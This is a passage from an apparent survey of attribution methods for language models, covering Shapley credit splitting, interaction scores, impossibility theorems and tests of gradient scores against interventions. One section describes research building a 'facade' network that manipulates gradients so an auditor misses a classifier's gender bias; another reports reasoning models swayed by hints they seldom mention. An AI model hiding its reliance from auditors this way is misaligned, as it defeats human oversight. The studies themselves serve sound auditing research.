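The grouping problem matters most when money depends on the scores. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit for an AI search answer among the websites that supplied information. It scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and the value of a key point is its best source's score. If two sources score 0.6 and 0.9, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the remaining 0.3, so they receive 0.3 and 0.6. For this kind of function, exact Shapley values can be calculated by sorting the scores, without testing combinations of sources.

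Dividing credit this way would also reward copying. If another site copied the original article, it would get half the credit, and if it submitted two copies as separate sources, it would get two-thirds. The scores measure how well a source supports the answer, not how much the source influenced the model that wrote the answer.

### Inputs that matter only together

Two inputs together can have a very different effect from the sum of their separate effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a sentiment classifier's output from positive to negative. Methods that give each word one score therefore tend to mark both "never" and "fails" as positive.

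Suppose the classifier's output is +1 if the sentence contains both words or neither, and −1 if it contains only one. Each word has a leave-one-out effect of 2, but removing both has no effect. The Shapley value of each word is 0, because it lowers the output by 2 when added first and raises it by 2 when added second. A separate score for each word can't show that the words reverse each other's effect.

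SPEX therefore gives scores to combinations of inputs as well as to single inputs. It approximates the output by a Fourier transform,

$$\hat f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{m \cdot k}\, F(k),$$

where $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are present, and $k$ marks the inputs that belong to a combination. The product $m \cdot k$ counts how many members of the combination are present. Each term is positive when this count is even and negative when it is odd. For "never fails", the combination of the two words has a coefficient $F$ of 1 and every other coefficient is 0.

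With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million combinations of up to five. SPEX can search them because it assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. It chooses the masks so that the model's outputs reveal sums of coefficients, many of which contain only one large coefficient. Flipping a chosen set of inputs in every mask, from present to absent or the reverse, changes the sign of each coefficient whose combination contains an odd number of those inputs. The sign changes over a series of such flips identify the large coefficient's combination. Kang and colleagues adapted this step from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals.

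The SPEX paper tested the method on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. It compared methods by $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the model's output over random masks that each method could explain. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20 percent better than methods that score each word or sentence separately.

SPEX also helped explain a mistake by GPT-4o mini. The researchers changed the familiar trolley puzzle so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed this mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences acted together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the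 puzzle.

In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the three-sentence combination that SPEX ranked as most important consisted of the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations list items without describing how they combine, so agreement with them is weak evidence for a particular interaction.

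The main disadvantage of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number roughly tenfold by using the fact that when a combination of inputs has a large coefficient, the smaller combinations formed by leaving out one input usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, this was true of more than 80 percent of those smaller combinations on average.

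ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy. On four datasets, its predictions of the model's output were about 15 to 25 percent better than those of a linear model like ContextCite's. But ProxySPEX relies on interacting inputs also having coefficients of their own, and with the invented numbers, neither word in "never fails" has one. Decision trees usually choose one input at a time, so they can miss a pair like this.

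ProxySPEX still needs many more model runs than ContextCite. For a text of 98 sentences, the smallest number of masks that Butler and colleagues tested comes to about 1,300, whereas ContextCite used 32. The extra runs are worthwhile only if interactions matter for your question. A newer method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

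Interaction scores can also detect redundancy. When a vision-language model described a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found positive interactions between the dog and the ball and negative ones between different parts of the dog. The negative scores mean that the parts of the dog together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, like $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$.

Butler and colleagues also report that Shapley-based scores can predict masked outputs worse than a constant equal to the average output. Redundancy could produce this result. If any one of three copies is enough for an output of 1, the Shapley values predict only ⅓ with one copy present and ⅔ with two. These errors give an $R^2$ of about −0.9. The Shapley values still divide the total correctly, but they poorly predict the output when only some of the copies are missing.

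### RISE

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method designed for repeated instructions and overlapping documents. Their score, RISE, measures how much a part of the prompt tells you about the output once you know all the other parts:

$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i; \hat T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j; \hat T \mid C_{\setminus j})}.$$

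Here $\hat T$ is the output, $C_{\setminus i}$ is everything in the prompt except $C_i$, and $I$ is the conditional mutual information. $I$ is an average over many possible prompts, so the definition doesn't directly give the influence of a part in one particular prompt.

Sengupta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for directions to a café. Person A says to turn left, and person B repeats the advice. They say A should get the credit for the left turn and B almost none. But their formula gives both people zero, because each person's advice adds nothing once you know the other's. They prove this result for exact duplicates. It also contradicts another of their results, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, because adding a copy lowers the original's score to zero.

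You can get the café answer by adding the advice in the order it was given. A then receives all the credit, because B's advice adds nothing to A's. If B had spoken first, B would have received all the credit. The Shapley value avoids this dependence on order by averaging each speaker's credit over both orders.

The experiments used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The researchers repeated instructions, paraphrased parts of the prompt, and reordered passages or made them overlap. They scored only cases in which the model's output stayed the same, measuring how similar the ranking of the parts remained and how much credit was divided among the duplicates.

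| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Top-5 overlap (higher is better) | Split between duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that RISE suppresses duplicates better than the other methods, but attention has a lower split. RISE also ranks last on both measures of stability. In another table, they report a split of only 0.06 to 0.10 and a stability of 0.69 to 0.74 for RISE, and they don't explain why the tables differ.

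A second test, using 30 examples with GPT-2, compared the effect of removing the two highest-scored parts with that of removing the two lowest. It also measured how much overlapping passages split the credit. RISE did better than attention on both measures, but its results were identical to leave-one-out's, including the standard deviations. This suggests that the two methods were the same in that test, so the test can't show that RISE improves on leave-one-out.

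In one example, perturbation assigned 92 percent of the credit to the question, while a simplified version of RISE assigned it almost none. The question does influence the answer, but Sengupta and colleagues treat the perturbation score as a mistake because removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. Keeping the question fixed and scoring the other parts is a simpler way to compare only the sources of evidence.

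### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about ranking features by overall importance when some features tend to occur together in a dataset, such as a borrower's income and debt ratio. They call a ranking faithful if it agrees with a model's attribution scores, stable if it stays the same when you retrain the model, and complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. This differs from completeness in integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.

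According to the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can change which of two correlated features a model relies on more. Suppose one trained model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for the second model too, which is unfaithful because that model relies more on the debt ratio.

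The proof is sound, but it assumes that retraining produces such reversals. Caraker and colleagues argue that random training on symmetric data makes them inevitable, though they acknowledge that one step in that argument is informal. They also trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets to measure how often reversals happen. In 52 datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10 percent of the models. None of the three correlated pairs in data from the lender Lending Club were unstable, so correlation alone was not enough to cause frequent reversals. They propose averaging the scores of about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the remaining difference is too small to be reliable.

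The theorem doesn't apply to the scores of one fixed language model, because there is no second model to reverse their order. Caraker and colleagues list a single deterministic model among the exceptions. Correlation in a dataset is also different from redundancy in a prompt. A model trained on emails that usually repeat the date might use only the first mention. The two mentions would be correlated but not redundant, and deleting the first would change the answer even if the second remained. Experiments on the model itself can show whether two inputs are redundant.

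The theorem matters if you want a ranking to remain valid after a developer retrains the model, or to describe language models in general. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small text encoder, to classify film reviews with five random seeds. They ranked words by the average attention each received, and found that 14.5 percent of neighbouring pairs, including "not" and "bad", changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. They describe this as suggestive evidence rather than an extension of the theorem to language models. Since attention is an unreliable guide to what a prediction depends on, the changes in ranking don't establish that the retrained models relied on different words.

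## Why a score does not determine how the model will behave

Even accurate scores for a fixed model may not determine how it will respond when its input changes. A prompt of 20 tokens has only 20 scores, but there are about a million combinations of tokens you could delete. The scores can't in general determine the outputs for all of these combinations, so many different models share any given set of scores. This is a case of non-identifiability, in which the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Models that behave identically can also get different scores.

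Losing information matters only if you can no longer use the scores to answer the question you care about. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that you can't count on being able to do so with a large group of methods, including integrated gradients.

### Different behaviour, the same score

Suppose a model has one input, its output is $f(x) = x$, and you want to explain its output at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. Any other function with the same values at 0 and 1 gets the same score, whatever it does elsewhere. One such function rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls steadily, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Raising the input slightly above 1 therefore lowers this function's output, though it raises the output of $f(x) = x$.

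| Function | Output at the baseline, 0 | Output at the input, 1 | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| falls to 0 at $x = 0.5$, then rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $7x - 3$ up to $x = 0.5$, then $x$ | −3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

So raising an input with a positive score may not raise the output, and the output may still depend on an input with a score of zero. The first and last functions have scores of 1 and 4, even though they are identical from 0.5 upwards.

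All four scores correctly measure the change from the baseline to the input, but it is a mistake to use them to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that made this mistake when it concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Both integrated gradients and SHAP, a version of Shapley values that fills in absent features from other examples, have these properties.

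Linearity and completeness extend the one-input argument to models with many inputs. If a model depends on only one of its features, these properties make that feature's score equal to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. The model can therefore behave in any way near the actual input and still have any score, because raising or lowering its output near the baseline changes the score without changing that local behaviour.

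Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose you want to know whether raising a feature raises the output (the null hypothesis) or lowers it (the alternative). A test takes the scores and returns the probability with which you reject the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, for whichever model in the null group makes this least likely. Its sensitivity, a statistical term unrelated to gradients, is the probability of correctly rejecting the null hypothesis, again for the least favourable model. The theorem is

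$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

We can choose one model from each group so that both have the same score for the feature and agree on everything else the test can use. The test then rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $q$ for both models. Its specificity is at most $1 - q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$, so the two add up to at most 1. A test can reach 1 without using the scores, either by flipping a fair coin (specificity ½, sensitivity ½) or by always rejecting (specificity 0, sensitivity 1).

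The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes you are asking about. This usually holds for small changes to a word's embedding when the baseline is zero or padding. It fails for a change all the way to the baseline, and if there is only one input, the score gives the exact change in the output in that case.

The second assumption is that the model could be any member of a rich class. For any local behaviour you test for, the class must contain functions that behave that way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. The assumption fails for linear models, whose scores do determine their behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous inputs, but say that the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

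### Tests on trained networks

The theorem is about worst-case models, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than this would suggest. The first is a calculation for the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ for between a quarter and a half of these functions, if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between ½ and 1.

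This result also seems to require that the baseline values average zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the average of $x^2$ is 0.64, which is within the stated range. But the score is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs disagree only when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which is true for about 2 percent of the functions.

The second kind of evidence is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five containing tables of measurements and three containing images. For 20 examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attribution scores could predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and whether the output varied more than in 80 percent of other cases.

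SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. Each feature was a single pixel, and when the researchers tried smaller changes, the output sometimes didn't change at all within the computer's precision. Many of the effects the methods had to predict may therefore have been tiny.

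None of these networks processed text. In the removal tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, integrated gradients did better than random scores on every language model tested. The two findings are compatible because they involve different changes to the input. Blanking out a word moves the input towards something like the baseline, so a removal test measures the effect of a change similar to the one that integrated gradients measures. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues involve small changes around the actual input, for which the baseline may be irrelevant.

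### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, you can try random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm, because a feature that doesn't matter can't change the output. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then $n$ random trials detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$ with probability

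$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05, with $L = 1$, five trials give a 92 percent probability. You would need about twice as many if the output changed only at the very edge of the range. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features you vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

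Many questions about language models concern only a few specific alternatives, so they need far fewer runs. To learn whether the answer changes when "Italy" replaces "France", you only have to run the model once more. Attribution scores are still useful when there are too many possible changes to try, since they can help you choose which ones to try first.

### The same behaviour, different scores

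Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how easily two models with identical predictions can have different gradients. Take any function $g$ of the input and add it to every logit. The probabilities don't change, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{z_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i.$$

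Adding the same differentiable function $g$ of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla z_i$ to $\nabla z_i + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any such function, the gradient of the logit you want to explain can be any vector at a given input.

Suppose each token of "The capital of France is" has a single number as its embedding, and the "Paris" logit has a slope of 2 with respect to "France" and 0 with respect to "The". Adding five times the number for "The" to every logit raises the slope for "The" from 0 to 5. "The" now appears to be the most influential word, even though the model's predictions are the same as before for every prompt.

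The difference between the "Paris" and "Lyon" logits has slopes of 3 and 0 both before and after the change. Adding $g$ to every logit doesn't change the difference between any two of them, because $(z_i + g) - (z_j + g) = z_i - z_j$. It doesn't change the gradient of the log-probability either. That gradient is $\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$, and the added $\nabla g$ terms cancel because the probabilities sum to one.

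You could make such a change to many language models by adding the same vector $c$ to every row of the output matrix $W$, which adds $c \cdot y$ to every logit. This would change the Semantic Scope's scores, which use a single row of $W$. It wouldn't change the scores of the other two Jacobian Scopes, since equal changes to all logits don't affect the Fisher Scope and the Temperature Scope doesn't use $W$.

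*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, an image classifier, without changing its probabilities, and then used Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps from gradients inside an image network. On photographs of football, the heatmaps based on logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while those based on probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

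Perturbation methods have the same weakness if they measure a logit. Removing a word changes $g$ as well as the original logit, so part of the measured effect has nothing to do with the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy.

Shifting every embedding can also change gradient × input scores without changing the outputs, as described earlier. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same problem. It compared two networks that classified handwritten digits and gave identical outputs, although a pixel value of zero meant black in one and white in the other. Their scores differed with a zero baseline but matched with a black image as the baseline.

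### Why ordinary logit gradients look meaningful

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks are informative anyway because a classifier's logits also describe, roughly, how typical an image is of each class. The gradient would then show how to make the image more typical of a class, which isn't necessarily what the classifier's decision depends on.

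They tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network to make its logits fit the distribution of images better, and its gradients became better at identifying pixels that could be removed without making the network less accurate. Training another network to fit the distribution worse made its gradients worse at this. The better-fitting network's gradients were even better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels could be removed from the ordinary network's input.

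A third network, trained only to keep its gradients small, also did well in both comparisons, so smoother gradients might explain the improvement just as well as a closer fit to the images. Either way, it is odd that one network's gradients are the best guide to another's behaviour. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanation.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the log-probabilities, but their gradients shrink toward zero when the model is confident, and a little noise can then obscure them. The difference between two logits is also unaffected by such a constant and avoids the softmax's saturation, but it requires a natural alternative token to compare with.

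### Gradients built to mislead

Two models can also make nearly identical predictions but have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding the wave $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ to the training loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10. The new slope is correct for changes much smaller than the width of a wave, but useless for predicting the effect of replacing a word. Gradients of log-probabilities and logit differences have the same problem.

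In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) used small changes in a language classifier's output to hide what the classifier relied on. They trained a second, smaller network, the facade, to give nearly equal scores to all answers while having large gradients at chosen words. They then merged it with a BERT classifier by adding the two networks' outputs. The BERT classifier still determined almost every prediction, but the merged model's gradients came mostly from the facade.

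The merged and original models made the same prediction 99 percent of the time on film reviews, and 98 percent of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the first word got the highest score before and after the merger, when the facade targeted that word. Gradient × input here ignores the sign.

| Task | Gradient × input, before | After | Integrated gradients, before | After |
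|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Biographies | 5.8% | 97.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Wang and colleagues used biographies to test whether a developer could conceal a model's bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians, using data in which few of the surgeons were women and few of the physicians were men. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15 percent above the average token on gradient × input. When the classifier was merged with a facade model designed to shift high scores to common words such as "the", the pronouns scored 56 percent below average, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the model made little use of gender.

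Integrated gradients resisted the manipulation well, but not completely. Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to implementation invariance, since the merged and original models were nearly the same function. The wave's slopes alternate between positive and negative along the path from the baseline, so they mostly cancel when averaged, which may explain the resistance more directly. But when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the first word got the highest integrated-gradients score in 47.8 percent of film reviews.

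Methods that only run the model on changed inputs, such as LIME, are unaffected by false gradients, though other researchers have found ways to fool LIME too. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that work as differently as possible, but they did not know whether one model could fool all of the methods at once.

These experiments used small BERT-era classifiers, and someone had to build the deception deliberately, so the results show that such deception is possible but not that it occurs in ordinary models. The merged model's gradients were correct derivatives, because its output did respond most steeply to tiny changes in the targeted words. They mislead only people who treat that steepness as evidence that a word matters to the prediction.

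### What escapes the theorem

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. The same paper proves that, for any differentiable model, the gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a feature within a small enough range of changes, a task on which integrated gradients can fail. How small the range must be depends on the model. For the wave, it is far smaller than the distance between two words, so the guarantee is little help with questions about replacing words.

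Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, which learns a ranking, mainly of a model's internal components, by training on a chosen objective. The first of their two reasons is that their scores are neither complete nor linear, since adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But that alone doesn't make the scores informative. If you subtract the average from a set of integrated-gradients scores, they are no longer complete, but anything you could infer from the new scores you could also have inferred from the old ones, so the limit on hypothesis tests still applies. Arora and colleagues show that one version of their method produces approximately these centred scores after a single training step.

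Their other, stronger reason is that the user chooses what the method optimises, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, so the scores come from measurements of the behaviour in question instead of from general axioms. ContextCite and AT2 have the same advantage because they fit their scores to the measured effects of deleting text. The advantage holds only when the question matches the training objective. Scores fitted to deletions may predict the effects of other deletions well but still be wrong about the effect of replacing one country's name with another.

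### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation of a model as a statistical estimate. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that methods for explaining AI models can produce similar false findings, since many give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

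In this framework, a researcher first specifies a collection of questions $q$ about the model, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. If $a(q)$ is the true answer and $\hat a_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the best explanation minimises the average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(a(q), \hat a_e(q)\big)\big].$$

The explanation is identifiable if only one allowed explanation achieves the minimum. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

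For example, suppose we explain the redundant inputs in $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ with two scores, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which predict how far the output falls when each input is removed. If we only consider removing both inputs, the output falls by 1, and any pair of scores that adds up to 1 predicts this perfectly, including $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(½, ½)$. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out one pair, because $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are equally simple.

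We can also ask how much the output falls when only the first input is removed, and when only the second is. The true answer to both questions is zero. If we use squared error and weight the three questions equally, the only best pair of scores is $(⅓, ⅓)$. But these scores predict a fall of ⅓ for each single removal and ⅔ for the double removal, so every prediction is off by ⅓. The extra questions make the explanation unique, but they also show that no pair of scores describes this function well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report the remaining error along with the explanation.

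It also recommends testing findings against randomised networks. You run the same analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights, compute a measure of fit each time, and count the copies that do at least as well as the real network. If there are $k$ of them, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty randomised copies are enough for a $p$-value below 0.05, since $1/21 \approx 0.048$. For example, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal vectors better than guessing at every layer. But they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers that used the vectors of 100 randomised copies, so their accuracy was not good evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

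Comparing a trained network with randomly weighted ones can show whether a result depends on what the network has learned, but not whether its attribution scores are accurate. The paper suggests measuring fit by the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions. A network with random weights still responds to its inputs, and a perfect attribution method would describe those responses perfectly. The correlation would therefore be 1 for the trained network and for every random one, giving a $p$-value of 1. To test accuracy, it makes more sense to keep the network and shuffle the scores among the tokens, much as removal tests compare a method with random rankings.

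The paper traces many failures of explanation methods to non-identifiability, but its experiments concern classifiers trained on internal vectors, not attribution scores. The theorem and the logit shift are therefore stronger evidence about attribution. Unlike with a brain or an economy, researchers can run a language model on any prompt they like, so when two explanations predict different outputs, they can usually find out which is right.

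## How well gradient scores predict the effects of interventions

You can find out what a changed prompt does by running the model on it, but there are often too many changes to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 500,000 ways to replace one word of "The capital of France is". Gradients from a single backward pass can estimate the effects of all of them. Several studies have checked such estimates by comparing gradient scores with the measured effects of interventions on the same items.

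### Predicting a word swap

Let $e$ be the embedding of "France", $e'$ the embedding of "Italy", and $g$ the gradient of the "Paris" logit $z$ at "France". To a first approximation, the swap changes the logit by

$$z(e') - z(e) \approx (e' - e) \cdot g.$$

The same $g$ works for any other word you might put in that position, so you only need one more dot product per word.

If $e'$ is a neutral placeholder instead of another word, the estimate becomes a score for the original word. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses this score to find which tokens in a response contributed to a high grade from a reward model, a network trained to grade responses.

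The formula assumes that the logit's slope stays the same from one embedding to the other. If the curvature is roughly constant, doubling the distance doubles the predicted change but quadruples the error. Swapping one word's embedding for another's can be a bigger move than setting it to zero, because two embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart.

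Suppose the "Paris" logit depends on the country through the term $6 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$, where $u$ is 3 for "France" and −3 for "Italy". The slope at "France" is about 0.27, so the formula predicts that replacing "France" with "Italy" will lower the logit by 1.6. It actually falls by 5.4. The formula is much more accurate for a small step, such as from 3 to 2.5, where it predicts a fall of 0.14 and the actual fall is 0.17. Computing the gradient at "Italy" as well would not reveal the problem, because the curve has the same slope there. Running the model with an embedding halfway between the two words would reveal it, because the logit falls by 2.7 at that point and the formula predicts 0.8.

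The smallest change you can make with real tokens is to replace one with a near neighbour in embedding space. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures sensitivity without gradients by making such swaps and comparing samples of the model's responses. Gradients are most likely to be accurate for these swaps, but people usually want to know the effects of larger ones.

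*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) directly tested a first-order prediction for a smaller change than a swap, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The study shrank one token's vector at one layer by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. The predicted fall is $\varepsilon$ times the dot product of the vector and its gradient. The median measured fall was within about 10 percent of the prediction.

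That is a good result, but it covers only the quarter of cases in which removing the vector had the largest effect, and a median can hide large overestimates and underestimates. Shrinking a vector keeps its direction, so normalization largely undoes the change before the next block uses the vector. Substituting a different word changes the direction, so the output can depart from the gradient's linear prediction in many more ways.

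### Edits inside a reasoning model

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how hints affect reasoning and compared gradient scores with larger interventions on recent models. Two models read anecdotes about ethical conflicts and were asked whether the author was in the wrong. Some prompts included the hint "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The hint lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. But a search of 500 responses from each model found only 4 mentions of the hint from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

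The hint's influence was traced by keeping each response fixed and training a small network to edit the model's internal vector at every position, just after the middle layer. The network was trained to make the model's next-token predictions without the hint match its predictions with the hint, or the reverse. For DeepSeek, the edits closed 47.8 percent of the gap between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence. Edits trained to reproduce the internal vectors themselves matched those vectors better but closed only 20.4 percent of the gap.

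Im and colleagues then used integrated gradients to divide the reduction in the gap among the edits, taking 16 steps from no edits to the full set. For comparison, they also removed each edit in turn, keeping the others, and measured how much the gap grew. The table gives the median rank correlation between each score and the measured effects. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the edits in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

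| Score | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Each correlation for integrated gradients covers only ten edits from a sequence, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random, and this selection raises the correlation. If the scores separated the two groups but ordered the edits within each group no better than chance, the correlation would still average about 0.76, provided the large scores were all positive. The reported correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore good evidence that integrated gradients finds influential edits, but weak evidence that it ranks them correctly.

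The comparison with edit size is also somewhat unfair, because picking edits for their extreme integrated-gradients scores spreads out those scores more than it spreads out the edit sizes. A wider spread makes a high correlation easier to get.

The correlations were lower when the researchers included every token, which they did for a small set of responses. They suspect that noise is the main cause, because most tokens have scores close to zero and small errors can easily change their order.

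RelP, which modifies the backward pass to follow relevance-propagation rules, did badly in this test. This may be because Im and colleagues computed its gradient with no edits in place, while each removal started with all the edits in place. Integrated gradients covers the whole path between these two states. RelP's modified rules could also be the cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

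The scores and removals both describe the trained edits, which are not part of the original model, so the researchers used the scores to form a hypothesis about the model itself. High scores clustered on the words of the question and on filler tokens, such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Copying the original model's vectors at those positions from one version of the prompt to the other closed 16.2 percent of the gap for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek. Across the tests, this was roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of copying the same number of randomly chosen vectors. The high-scoring positions do matter in the original model, although most of the hint's influence must travel by other routes.

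### When the score explains a different output

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found much weaker agreement. They used GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a learned set, in this case of 32,768. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and computed attribution scores for the probes. They then raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

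When the probe was a small neural network, the size of the integrated-gradients scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the size of the interventions' effects across 116 features. SHAP had the same correlation, and gradient × input had a correlation of 0.20, which was not statistically significant. None of the three methods predicted the direction of the effects (correlations from −0.16 to −0.03). The methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so attribution methods can give similar rankings and still all predict an intervention's effects poorly.

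But the test compared scores for the probe's output with effects on GPT-2's output. A probe may rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses the next word, and even perfect scores for the probe would then fail to predict what GPT-2 does. The study is a good reason for caution when drawing conclusions about a model from explanations of a probe, but it doesn't show how well the gradient of GPT-2's own logit difference would have predicted the effects.

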